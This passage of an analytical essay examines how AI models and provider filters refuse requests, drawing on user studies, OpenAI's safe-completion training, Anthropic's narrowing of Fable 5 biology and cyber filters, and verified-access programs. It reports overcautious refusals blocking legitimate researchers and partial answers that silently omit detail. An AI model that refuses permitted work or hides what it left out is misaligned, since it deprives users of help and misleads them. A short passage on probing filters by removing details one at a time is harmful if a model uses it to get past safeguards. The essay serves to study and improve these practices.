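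Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, compared five ways of responding to requests that could be innocent or malicious. They recruited 480 people in the United States and showed each of them eight requests, which produced 3,840 ratings of request-response pairs. Each request came with a motive for the participant to adopt. In one, the participant asks for classic jokes, either as a humorist compiling a coffee-table book or as someone looking for jokes to turn against particular groups. The participant then saw one of five prewritten responses:

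- a flat refusal
- a refusal with a reason
- a redirection, which declines but offers related information
- partial compliance, which gives general information and withholds actionable detail
- a full answer

Of the five response types, participants liked full answers best, even when their assigned motive was malicious, and flat refusals least. Partial compliance came second, with ratings closer to those of full answers than to those of flat refusals. Explanations and redirections ranked between partial compliance and flat refusals.

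The type of response mattered much more than the motive, but this doesn't quite support Zheng and colleagues' conclusion that providers should concentrate on writing better refusals rather than detecting intent. Participants were given their motive only as a sentence on a screen, and the researchers couldn't confirm that they stayed in their roles, so motive could look unimportant because people ignored it. Measuring satisfaction also can't show whether intent matters, because a humorist and a bigot may be equally pleased with a list of jokes even though a provider might want to help only one of them.

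The partial answers in the study were also deliberately vague, with no indication that anything was missing, which Zheng and colleagues call "an illusion of compliance". Participants didn't have to use the answers, so they had little reason to notice the gap, but a biologist following a vague protocol would discover it in the laboratory. The hidden limits on Fable 5 caused the same problem. Redirection, in which the model openly declines before offering something else, scored lower than partial compliance, so partial compliance may have scored better partly because it hid the omission.

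Models rarely gave partial answers of this kind. The nine that Zheng and colleagues tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used partial compliance less than the other kinds of refusal. One likely reason is the reward models that developers use in training, which score responses to teach a model which ones to give. Most of the six reward models in the study tended to score partial compliance below the other refusals, and several favored a flat refusal when the motive was malicious. Low scores may be partly justified for vague answers presented as complete, but a model trained on these scores would learn to avoid the refusal that users dislike least.

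Earlier work also found that flat refusals frustrate people. In *As an AI language model, I cannot*, Wester and colleagues (2024) ran two studies of refusals, one on those due to technical limits and one on those due to policy. Participants rated brief refusals without a reason as more frustrating and less useful, and generally appreciated those that steered them toward something else. Pasch likewise found that when people voted on responses to their own prompts, detailed refusals that engaged with the request did better than formulaic ones.

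### When explanations help

A reason that makes one refusal easier to accept might not help with repeated refusals. Nahar, Lee and colleagues tested this in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, with 599 participants who each rated 18 responses to questions on subjects such as health and law. Some responses were correct, and others were hallucinations (plausible but false answers). One group saw no refusals. The other four groups saw two or four refusals, with or without a short reason.

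Participants who saw refusals were most satisfied with correct answers, but they preferred hallucinations to refusals, even though they rated the hallucinations as less accurate than the correct answers. Training a model only to please users could therefore teach it to make something up instead of declining.

Explanations helped only when refusals were rare. Among people who saw two refusals, giving a reason raised average satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. Among those who saw four, it rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference that could be due to chance. But the study used only two stock reasons: that the system lacked information, or that it had found conflicting information. People who saw four refusals with explanations read each reason twice, so the repetition may have annoyed them more than the number of refusals did. Reasons specific to each request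 might help more when refusals are frequent.

When refusals came without explanations, people disliked each one about equally whether they saw two or four. Overall ratings of the system didn't clearly differ among the five groups. But four refusals in about 17 minutes is a mild test compared with months of blocked work.

These refusals were about missing knowledge, not safety, so explanations of safety refusals could work better or worse. Users may feel accused by a safety refusal in a way they wouldn't when a system says it lacks information, and Pasch's voters disliked ethical refusals more than technical ones. But a good explanation of a safety refusal could also be more useful, because it could tell a legitimate user what to change.

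Models often give a different kind of reason for safety refusals. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models. In about 70% of the refusals, the model gave an ethical reason, such as the harm or illegality of the request. It gave no reason in 23% and cited the provider's rules in 6%. In 39%, the model also provided a safer alternative.

An ethical reason may suit a refusal to help with a violent crime, but giving one accuses an innocent person if the model has misread a harmless request. Even when refusing requests about suicide and self-harm, the models called the request or its purpose morally wrong about 40% of the time. Li and colleagues didn't measure how users reacted, but some people who had sought mental health support from chatbots felt judged or abandoned after even milder refusals. Citing the provider's rule avoids the accusation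 and is more accurate when a crude filter has made the decision.

### How safe-completion training works

OpenAI tried to make partial answers more common by changing what it rewards in training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which the company used for GPT-5. Earlier training taught a model to judge the request, then either answer it fully or refuse. In the paper's example, a user asks for the electrical details needed to ignite a firework composition from a distance. OpenAI's older model o3 supplied them when the request read like a technical exercise, but refused when the same request was worded more bluntly.

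Safe-completion training judges the answer instead. The model first learns from examples to choose among a direct answer, general guidance without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. It then responds to many prompts, and other AI models score each response for helpfulness (*h*) and safety (*s*), both from 0 to 1. The reward is *h* × *s*. A response can earn a high *h* by doing the task or by declining with a clear reason and useful alternatives. The scores in this table are invented.

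| Response | *h* | *s* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dangerous instructions | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General guidance | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Guidance with some risky detail | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

General guidance gets a much higher reward than a flat refusal, so the model learns to give it. The last row shows a weakness of the method. If risky detail lowers the safety score only slightly, the model gets a higher reward for including it. OpenAI therefore depends on graders that can identify risky details, which is hard in a field like virology.

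Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completion training on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT. GPT-5 Thinking gave safe responses more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, and its safe responses were also more helpful. But the two models differ in many ways besides their safety training. A better comparison used two experimental models that differed only in that training, and it found that safe-completion training improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same on benign and malicious ones.

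In that comparison, helpfulness on malicious prompts rose by more than one point on a four-point scale, but it rose only slightly on benign and dual-use ones. So the method mainly improved refusals of requests that looked malicious. Some of those requests may have been legitimate, because OpenAI's classifier tended to label ambiguous prompts as malicious. The gain was also larger in biology, where the model with safe-completion training was about half a point more helpful and equally safe on 620 prompts related to biological risk.

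Human reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy agreed with the automatic scores. They found the experimental model with the new training more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the one with the older training more helpful in 30%, with the rest tied. They rated 90% of responses from the model with the new training safe, compared with 87% from the other. OpenAI ran all of these tests on its own method.

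GPT-5 answers the fireworks request without giving figures. It recommends the manufacturer's data and the relevant safety standards, and offers to draft a checklist for suppliers or a circuit template without numbers. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* presents this as an improvement on o3. It may well be one for the public, but o3 would have given a licensed technician the full answer, while GPT-5 refers them to the manual. Safe-completion training replaces some full answers as well as some flat refusals, so a provider's refusal count could fall while some legitimate users get less help.

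### What later models have shown

Partial answers remained uncommon in several later tests. *DUAL-Bench* (2025) used prompts that combine images and text, and found that the GPT-5 models gave safe completions more often than any other family, but only 7.9% of the time on average. In Li and colleagues' test, the 16 models partly complied with 4% of harmful prompts, though many refusals included alternatives.

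*OpenSafeIntent* (2026) looks more closely at what makes a partial answer safe. Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues wrote benign, dual-use and malicious versions of 115 tasks and sent them to 20 models. GPT-5.4, the newest OpenAI model tested, had the highest average score for help that stayed safe, but that was only 0.56 out of 1. A perfect score isn't realistic, because there is often little safe help to give on a malicious request.

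On the dual-use prompts, an AI grader judged 58% of general answers about the risky topic unsafe, because they could reveal weak points or useful mechanisms even without step-by-step instructions. It judged only 19% of answers unsafe when the model turned the request into a safer task and gave concrete help with that. In the fireworks case, the supplier checklist takes this safer approach, while a general explanation of ignition circuits would stay on the risky topic.

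Direct answers were unsafe 52% of the time, slightly less often than general ones. Models probably gave direct answers to the less risky prompts and became vaguer as the risk increased, so this difference doesn't show that removing detail makes an answer more dangerous. The same kind of selection could explain part of the advantage of reframing. The grader's harm scores for dual-use answers differed from people's by an average of 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 3, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

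Wording still had a large effect. Uppaal and colleagues tried five versions of each dual-use prompt, all with the same meaning, and in about a quarter of cases a model responded safely to some and unsafely to others. Safe-completion training was meant to reduce this inconsistency. When asked separately, GPT-5.4 could often recognize that a prompt called for a restricted answer or a refusal, even though its original response had included unsafe detail.

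In cybersecurity, a model's training may now matter less than the filters around it. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 430 vulnerable programs. The seven closed models, which included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, produced 5,614 refusals, and 99.5% of them came from provider filters or fallbacks. The test ended whenever a fallback began, so in some of these cases a real user would have received a weaker model's answer. Training a model to give partial answers can't soften a refusal if a filter stops the model first, and GPT-6 Astra's refusals were immediate in 863 of 865 cases.

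Instead of refusing a request that a filter flags, a provider could send it to a model with instructions to give only safe, related help, then check the answer with a second filter before the user sees it. Unlike an ordinary fallback, this would limit the detail in the answer without necessarily using a less capable model.

### Objections to softer refusals

Most of the evidence for partial answers so far comes from ratings, which are good evidence that flat refusals annoy people but only weak evidence that partial answers save them time. Participants in Nahar and colleagues' study preferred false answers to refusals, so a response can satisfy users without solving their problem. The votes in Pasch's study are closer to real choices, but they don't show whether users finished their work either. A provider could find out by taking requests that its filter would block but specialists have judged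 legitimate, randomly assigning each one a flat refusal, a specific explanation or a partial answer, and comparing how many users retried, left or completed the task.

A partial answer can also leave the user just as stuck. The fireworks technician needs a number, and a checklist for asking the manufacturer may only postpone the problem. In the cost example above, where *C* is 4.7, if a partial answer lets half of the users who would have given up finish at a cost of 5 instead of 20, *C* falls by 0.05 × 15 = 0.75, to 3.95. But if every blocked user also spends an extra minute reading the answer before discovering that the key step is missing, that adds 1 at $60 an hour, and *C* rises to 4.95, which is higher than with the flat refusal.

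Stating at the start what the answer omits would avoid most of that wasted minute. Users often can't tell what is missing or why. Weidener and colleagues' judges examined models that frequently gave partial answers to dual-use protein-design prompts, and linked only 32.4% of those answers to a safety concern. A biologist may therefore not know whether a model left out a step for safety or couldn't produce it.

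Another worry is that explanations could show attackers what triggers a filter. No one appears to have tested how much they reveal. Suppose a request contains eight details, one of which triggered the block. Someone who removes them one at a time needs 4.5 attempts on average, while someone who knows which detail was responsible needs one. The explanation would help a microbiologist revising the request by hand, but it would save very little time for an attacker whose program tries all eight versions automatically.

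An explanation does help an attacker, though, because it can reduce the number of failed attempts, each of which gives the provider another chance to notice the probing. A reasonable compromise is to name the broad category that triggered the block, such as biology, but not the exact words, and to say whether the user can appeal. Anthropic's API already reports categories of this kind. The explanation should also come from the filter. If the model didn't make the decision, any reason it gives is a guess, which may be why some Reddit users in Gao and colleagues' study received explanations that made no sense.

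The most serious objection to partial answers is that they could supply parts of something harmful. Saebo and colleagues tested this with software flaws. Experts rated demonstrations of a flaw from level 1, which shows only that the flaw can be reached, to level 4, which achieves an attacker's goal or comes very close. Two AI models then tried to build working attacks with and without a demonstration to start from. Level 4 demonstrations raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's successes from 15 to 26 out of 27. Level 3 demonstrations raised its successes from 14 to 17 out of 24, and MiMo V2.6 Pro's from 11 to 18. Saebo and colleagues report that the benefit jumped between levels 2 and 3.

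Part of an attack can therefore be almost as useful as the whole or of little use, and a provider can measure how useful it is before deciding what to release. This isn't easy to judge, as pairs of experts agreed only 82.4% of the time on whether a demonstration fell above or below the line between levels 2 and 3.

Safe completion tends to produce milder mistakes. Yuan and colleagues rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses to the biology prompts as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. They scored each response separately, however, so the result doesn't show what an attacker could learn by combining many mildly harmful ones. Partial answers also reduce risk only where the model would otherwise have answered in full, and they increase it where the model would have refused. A provider that replaces flat refusals with partial answers should therefore check each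 new answer against what the user has already received, at least in biology and cybersecurity.

### Choosing a response

The best response depends mainly on which part of the answer is dangerous and what the user could do without it.

| Situation | Suitable response |
|---|---|
| The request is harmless | A full answer, since a partial one is still a mistake |
| Only some of the detail is dangerous | Concrete help with a safer version of the task, stating what is missing |
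| The user needs exactly the dangerous detail | A short refusal that names the blocked category and suggests another source |
| The user openly states a harmful aim | A brief refusal that reveals nothing about the filter |
| The user may be in distress | A clear limit without moral judgment, and an offer of immediate help |
| An unattended agent sent the request | A refusal that software can detect |

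A clear refusal is better for an agent than a vague partial answer, which its software could wrongly treat as a finished step. A more polite or informative refusal will probably make little difference to someone whose legitimate work triggers a filter every day, because they need the filter to stop blocking that work.

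## Narrower filters and verified access

A provider can narrow a filter so that it no longer flags a certain kind of work from anyone. The provider can also relax the filter only for users whose identity and purpose it has checked, which is called verified access. Anthropic did both with Claude Fable 5 and its successors between June and November 2026.

| Date | Change | Figure from Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
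| June 9 | Fable 5 launches with almost all biology blocked | Safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns with a stricter cyber filter | The filter stops the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases |
| August 7 | Narrower biology filter | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| September 1 | Fable 5.1, with a narrower cyber filter | About 60% fewer cyber interventions per Claude Code session |
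| November 9 | Fable 5.2, with strong biology and cyber filters still in place | Scores 0.7 points below the less restricted version on a science benchmark |

### Rewriting the biology rules

The biology filter is a classifier that learns from what Anthropic calls a constitution, a document that sets out what to block and what to allow. To narrow the filter, Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting this document to describe harmless uses in detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. It then prepared new training data based on the revised rules and retrained the classifier. Finally, it checked that the new version still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research while letting more harmless questions through.

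It makes sense to start with the labeling rules, because a classifier learns the mistakes in its training labels. If the rules count every mention of a pathogen as risky, the labels will mark a nurse's question about a strep test as risky, and more training will reinforce the mistake. A working microbiologist can point out which details are routine.

In Anthropic's tests, the new filter reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% across its products. Most of the improvement was in everyday questions, such as what a lab result means or how a disease causes its symptoms, and clinicians could also get more help. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Constantin quotes one observer joking that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies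 are made", so some everyday questions may still have failed.

In August, Anthropic's 85% figure covered all biology-related fallbacks, but its later *Made with Fable 5.1* applies the figure only to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If the launch filter had blocked 900 everyday questions and 100 research requests, an 85% drop in the everyday blocks alone would leave 135 of them and all 100 research blocks. The total would fall from 1,000 to 235, or by about 77%.

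The harm to users would fall much less. If an everyday block does 1 unit of harm, because the fallback model answers well enough, and a research block does 20, the total drops from 2,900 to 2,135, or by 26%. Anthropic removed the blocks that were easiest to recognize as mistakes, and these were probably also the least harmful.

It also improved what blocked users receive. Flagged biology requests went to Opus 4.8 at launch and to the newer Opus 5 by August. On the newer Terminal-Bench 4.0, Opus 5 scored 52.3%, while Fable 5 scored 42.0% with its filters on. For some work, then, a user might have lost nothing by falling back to Opus 5. Fable 5.1 moved ahead in September with 55.8%, so the loss from a fallback can grow or shrink without any change to the filter.

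### Loosening the cyber filter

Fable 5.1's cyber filter intervenes about 60% less often per Claude Code session than "the previous safeguards on Fable 5". Those safeguards may not be the ones from launch. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Fable 5 had returned in July with a new classifier designed to stop the Amazon technique. If that classifier had, for example, raised interventions from 10 to 20 per 1,000 sessions, a 60% cut would bring them down to 8, only 20% below the launch rate. Anthropic confirms in the Fable 5.1 system card that the new filters produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch. They still trigger more readily than Opus 5's filters.

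Some users mistook the filters' effects for a decline in the model itself. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that in July, people insisted Fable 5 had come back less intelligent. Within a day, an outside tester found that the model was the same and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

Part of the 60% drop in interventions comes from a change in what Anthropic permits. Fable 5.1 can look for vulnerabilities in source code, which the earlier rules restricted. Anthropic still redirects penetration testing (authorized attempts to break into a system), exploit writing and searches for flaws in compiled programs to its Opus models. If, for example, 40 of every 100 earlier interventions were for work that is now allowed, the rule change alone would eliminate those 40. The classifier would have to eliminate only 20 of the other 60 to reach the published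 figure. Defenders would benefit from all 60 eliminated interventions, but only those 20 would be evidence of a more precise filter.

Anthropic uses the 60% figure both for false positives and for all interventions. The figure can be right for both only if almost every intervention was a mistake or if justified and mistaken interventions fell at the same rate. The system card defines a false positive as a use that the classifier "is not intended to block". Under that definition, blocking a penetration tester who has a signed contract isn't a false positive, because Anthropic intends to block penetration testing. The definition works for checking whether a filter follows its rules, but it misses many of the legitimate users whom those rules exclude.

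The system card also explains that Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model's cyber abilities had increased. A more capable model can do more damage when a harmful request gets through, so a filter strict enough for one version may be too loose for the next. Users may therefore see a filter narrow and then widen again.

The filters were still lowering Fable 5.1's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in September. Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, scored 60.9%, 5.1 points more than Fable 5.1. That gap is more than half of Mythos 5.1's 8.6-point lead over Opus 5. paddo attributes it to cyber filters triggering on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. That may be partly right, but Anthropic describes the tasks it handed to Opus 4.8 as cybersecurity tasks, so the filters may have been meant to catch some of them.

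The November models follow the same arrangement, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests scientific work by AI agents, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. In September, each model's score on that test had a standard error of roughly 4 points, so the 0.7-point gap could easily be due to chance.

That result is of little use to a protein designer or a penetration tester. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports protein-design and cybersecurity scores for Mythos 5.2 but not for Fable 5.2. On protein design, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. On rediscovering known software vulnerabilities, Mythos scored 89.6% and Opus scored 81.3%. If those differences hold in practice, a protein designer would gain more from having Opus's filters relaxed than from switching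 from an unfiltered Opus to Mythos.

### What the reductions leave unknown

A percentage reduction is hard to interpret without the starting rate. Anthropic's launch figure, under 5% of sessions, isn't that rate because it covers all safeguards together, while the later reductions count only biology fallbacks or cyber interventions in Claude Code.

For some users, an 85% reduction could still leave frequent blocks. If the launch filter stopped every biology question a user asked, the filter would still stop about one in seven after an 85% cut. Over ten questions, that user would have about an 80% chance of at least one fallback, or less if blocks cluster.

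Anthropic also hasn't said how many more harmful requests the new biology filter misses, if any. A filter can block fewer harmless questions because it better distinguishes them from harmful ones or because it has become more lenient overall, and Anthropic's explanation involves both. In the example above, stopping one harmful request prevents 5 million units of harm. If blocking an everyday question does 1 unit of harm, loosening the filter reduces total harm only if it frees more than 5 million everyday questions for each additional harmful request it lets through. This may well be true of questions about lab results, which are common and seldom useful to an attacker, but no one outside Anthropic can check until it publishes the miss rate.

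There is somewhat more evidence for the cyber filter. Anthropic commissioned tests from two outside organizations and automated attacks from the security company Gray Swan, and found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity. That is reassuring about the worst failures, but it doesn't show what share of harmful requests pass or whether less severe jailbreaks became easier.

The published reductions also don't measure whether people stopped using workarounds. Users who still leave out risky-sounding words, or who moved their biology work elsewhere and never heard about the change, cause no fallbacks whether or not the new filter is better.

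### How verified access works

Verified access is older than Fable 5. In 2025 Anthropic let some users work without the classifiers it had introduced against biological weapons. It vetted them by hand, checking whether their organization was legitimate, followed its policies and had good information security.

Anthropic's current Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards, while other safeguards stay in place. Anthropic developed the program with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by September. At that point it offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organizations. By November it had expanded the program. Anthropic stores data from Mythos models for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse.

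Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the requirements for security work in three tiers. For biology, OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* covers the company's main models, and *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* covers its specialized ones. The table compares them.

| Program | Who can apply | Main checks | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic cyber: Defense Access | Organizations and individuals | Photo ID or business details, description of the work, account security | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities |
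| Anthropic cyber: Red Team Access | Organizations | Evidence of professional testing, staff background checks, controlled devices | Penetration testing, exploit development |
| Anthropic cyber: Specialized Access | Organizations | In-depth review with the US government | Testing of critical systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organizations | Identity, authority to apply, research purpose, controls on insiders | Approved biology research on main models |
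| OpenAI GPT-Rosalind | Organizations with business agreements, labs at US universities | Identity, affiliation, intended use | Life sciences models, with frontier work in a higher tier |

Approval is slower for riskier work. Anthropic aims to answer Defense Access applications in two days and Red Team Access applications in two weeks, though it says high demand is currently delaying Red Team decisions. It sets no target for Specialized Access. Two days is reasonable for planned work but much too slow for a team responding to an intrusion, as Hugging Face's was. That team would have had to apply beforehand.

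After an organization is approved, an administrator on most products also has to assign the new access to a workspace or a role before anyone can use it. GPT-6 Rosalind Research, OpenAI's most advanced biology model in the program, stays off for its first two weeks in large companies' workspaces unless an administrator turns it on. Red Team Access allows up to 75 users. If an organization exceeds that limit in Anthropic's developer console, all its workspaces lose the access until it removes enough people.

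Anthropic warns approved users that its filters may still block work their tier allows. The cyber program also doesn't relax the biology filter, so someone who secures software for a virology laboratory could pass the cyber check and still have requests blocked by the biology filter.

Neither company appears to have published how many applicants it has approved or rejected. The closest figure for uptake is from Project Glasswing, Anthropic's earlier program for giving Mythos models to organizations that secure software. Anthropic expanded it by about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries. The delays in Red Team reviews suggest strong demand for verified access, but they could also mean Anthropic has few reviewers.

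### Why identity helps

The main argument for verified access is that it provides evidence of intent that a request's text can't. An attacker can copy a vaccine developer's request and claim the same purpose, but would find it much harder to invent a registered laboratory with a record of relevant research. OpenAI says its checks help distinguish "credible, well-governed life-sciences users" from people with no legitimate scientific need.

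In the earlier example, one flagged request in a million is harmful, and a block prevents 5 units of harm on average, at a loss of 4.7 units. Suppose attackers and legitimate users are equally likely to apply for verified access, and the provider approves 90% of the legitimate applicants and 1% of the attackers. Among approved users, the odds that a flagged request is harmful fall by a factor of 90. A block would then prevent only about 0.06 units of harm, so the provider should answer. Attackers may also be less willing to show a passport, which would reduce the risk further.

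The result changes if the possible harm is a hundred times greater. A block would then prevent about 5.6 units of harm even among approved users, slightly more than the 4.7 units they would lose. That supports stricter checks for the most dangerous work, as in Anthropic's upper tiers. But a professional may lose far more than 4.7 units from a block, which would favor answering.

This suggests using the two remedies for different kinds of requests. Narrowing the filter works when the text of a request shows that it is harmless, as with a question about a patient's blood test. It helps everyone, including people who would never think of applying for access. For dual-use work, where the text can't show whether a request is harmless, a narrower filter would also help attackers, so checking the user makes more sense.

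Approved accounts can still be stolen or misused, so the programs require much more than a name. Anthropic requires multi-factor authentication, in which a user confirms a login in more than one way, and organizations must replace their software's access keys at least every seven days. OpenAI requires organizations to name a person to watch for insider threats and to report any suspected misuse within 24 hours. They must also cover certain legal costs if someone uses their access in violation of the terms.

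### Who is left out

These requirements favor large institutions. OpenAI's biology program doesn't accept individuals. GPT-Rosalind's academic plan is limited to labs at US universities, and the principal investigator (the scientist who leads the lab) or a designated lab lead has to apply. In *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, which describes an earlier program for selected institutions, OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work.

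Several people describe this friction in *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*. OpenAI's filter blocked a virologist in Taiwan from asking whether infected cells become more or less acidic as a virus replicates. The virologist pays for a personal account and couldn't apply for trusted access because it requires an institutional account, which their university has no budget for. They said the policy was forcing them to switch to another service. An independent researcher couldn't get the model to check the spelling in a manuscript they had already written.

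The thread began with a user who had an important deadline in August and left Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, working on a research task overnight. Codex stopped with a warning that eligible researchers could apply for trusted access. The user asked for whatever part of the answer was allowed and got the same warning. Applying for access couldn't have saved the job that night, even if OpenAI had eventually approved the application, but an automatic fallback to a weaker model might have.

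The complaints in the thread show that the eligibility rules exclude some people who appear to be doing ordinary research, although they can't show how common these experiences are. One diabetes researcher in the thread, annoyed by delays and occasional blocks in GPT-6 Astra, planned to return to Claude. Switching might not help much, because Anthropic also redirects life sciences research from its Fable models to Opus.

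A PhD student in the United States who has worked in immunology for five years proposes a yearly check for individuals, which could combine a background check with transcripts, grant applications, publications and a questionnaire. Providers can verify individuals, as Anthropic does through Defense Access, where independent security researchers can qualify with a photo ID, a description of their work and, in some cases, a live selfie. But the student admits that a background check would be easier for US citizens, so the proposal might do little for the virologist in Taiwan.

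There is also a reason to prefer organizations, which can provide oversight that an independent researcher can't. A university can investigate misconduct, remove a student's access and make sure that no one person controls everything. OpenAI's lower GPT-Rosalind tier, Discovery, is a possible compromise because it supports everyday scientific work under stricter monitoring than the frontier tier. OpenAI could offer verified individuals a similar tier that allows routine data analysis and manuscript editing but still blocks the most dangerous requests.

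Moving verified professionals into separate programs also raises the share of attackers among the remaining users, as can happen when legitimate users switch to other models. If the provider keeps the general filter strict as a result, the students and independent researchers who remain are hurt most.

### Checking whether a change worked

A provider that narrows a filter or opens an access program should measure both how the safeguard performs and what users do, before and after the change. Comparing two months can mislead when other things change at the same time. The Fable 5.1 release introduced a new cyber filter, a more capable model and a cut of about 25% in the cost of typical use, all on the same day. If security work on Claude increased that September, any of the three could have caused it. Giving the new filter to randomly chosen accounts first, while keeping the model and price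 the same for everyone, would isolate the filter's effect.

The provider should count workarounds per task attempted as well as per block. Suppose a filter blocks 100 of every 1,000 legitimate tasks, and users retry 40 of them. After the change, it blocks 15, and users retry 9. The share of blocks that lead to a retry has risen from 40% to 60%, perhaps because the remaining blocks affect more important work. But retries have fallen from 40 to 9 per 1,000 tasks, so users spend far less effort on them.

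Missed harmful requests need a separate test, because they are too rare in normal use to count reliably. The provider can run the old and new filters on the same set of harmful requests, including disguised ones and tasks split into pieces. The set has to be large, because a filter that misses none of 300 test requests could still have a true miss rate as high as about 1% on requests of that kind.

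| Compare before and after | How to measure it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| False refusals | Share of legitimate tasks blocked in each field, with specialists judging a sample | Users may already avoid words that trigger the filter |
| Missed harmful requests | Share of the same harmful test set that gets through | The test may be too small or too easy |
| Retries after a block | Repeated, reworded or split requests per 1,000 tasks, including in new chats | Habitual rewording can continue without a block |
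| Abandoned sessions | Share of blocked tasks still unfinished a day later, according to a follow-up survey | An inactive session may mean the user finished elsewhere |
| Departures | Share of affected users' work that goes to other tools | A competitor may cut its price in the same month |
| Returns | Share of users who left and later brought the same kind of work back | Former users may not know the filter has changed |
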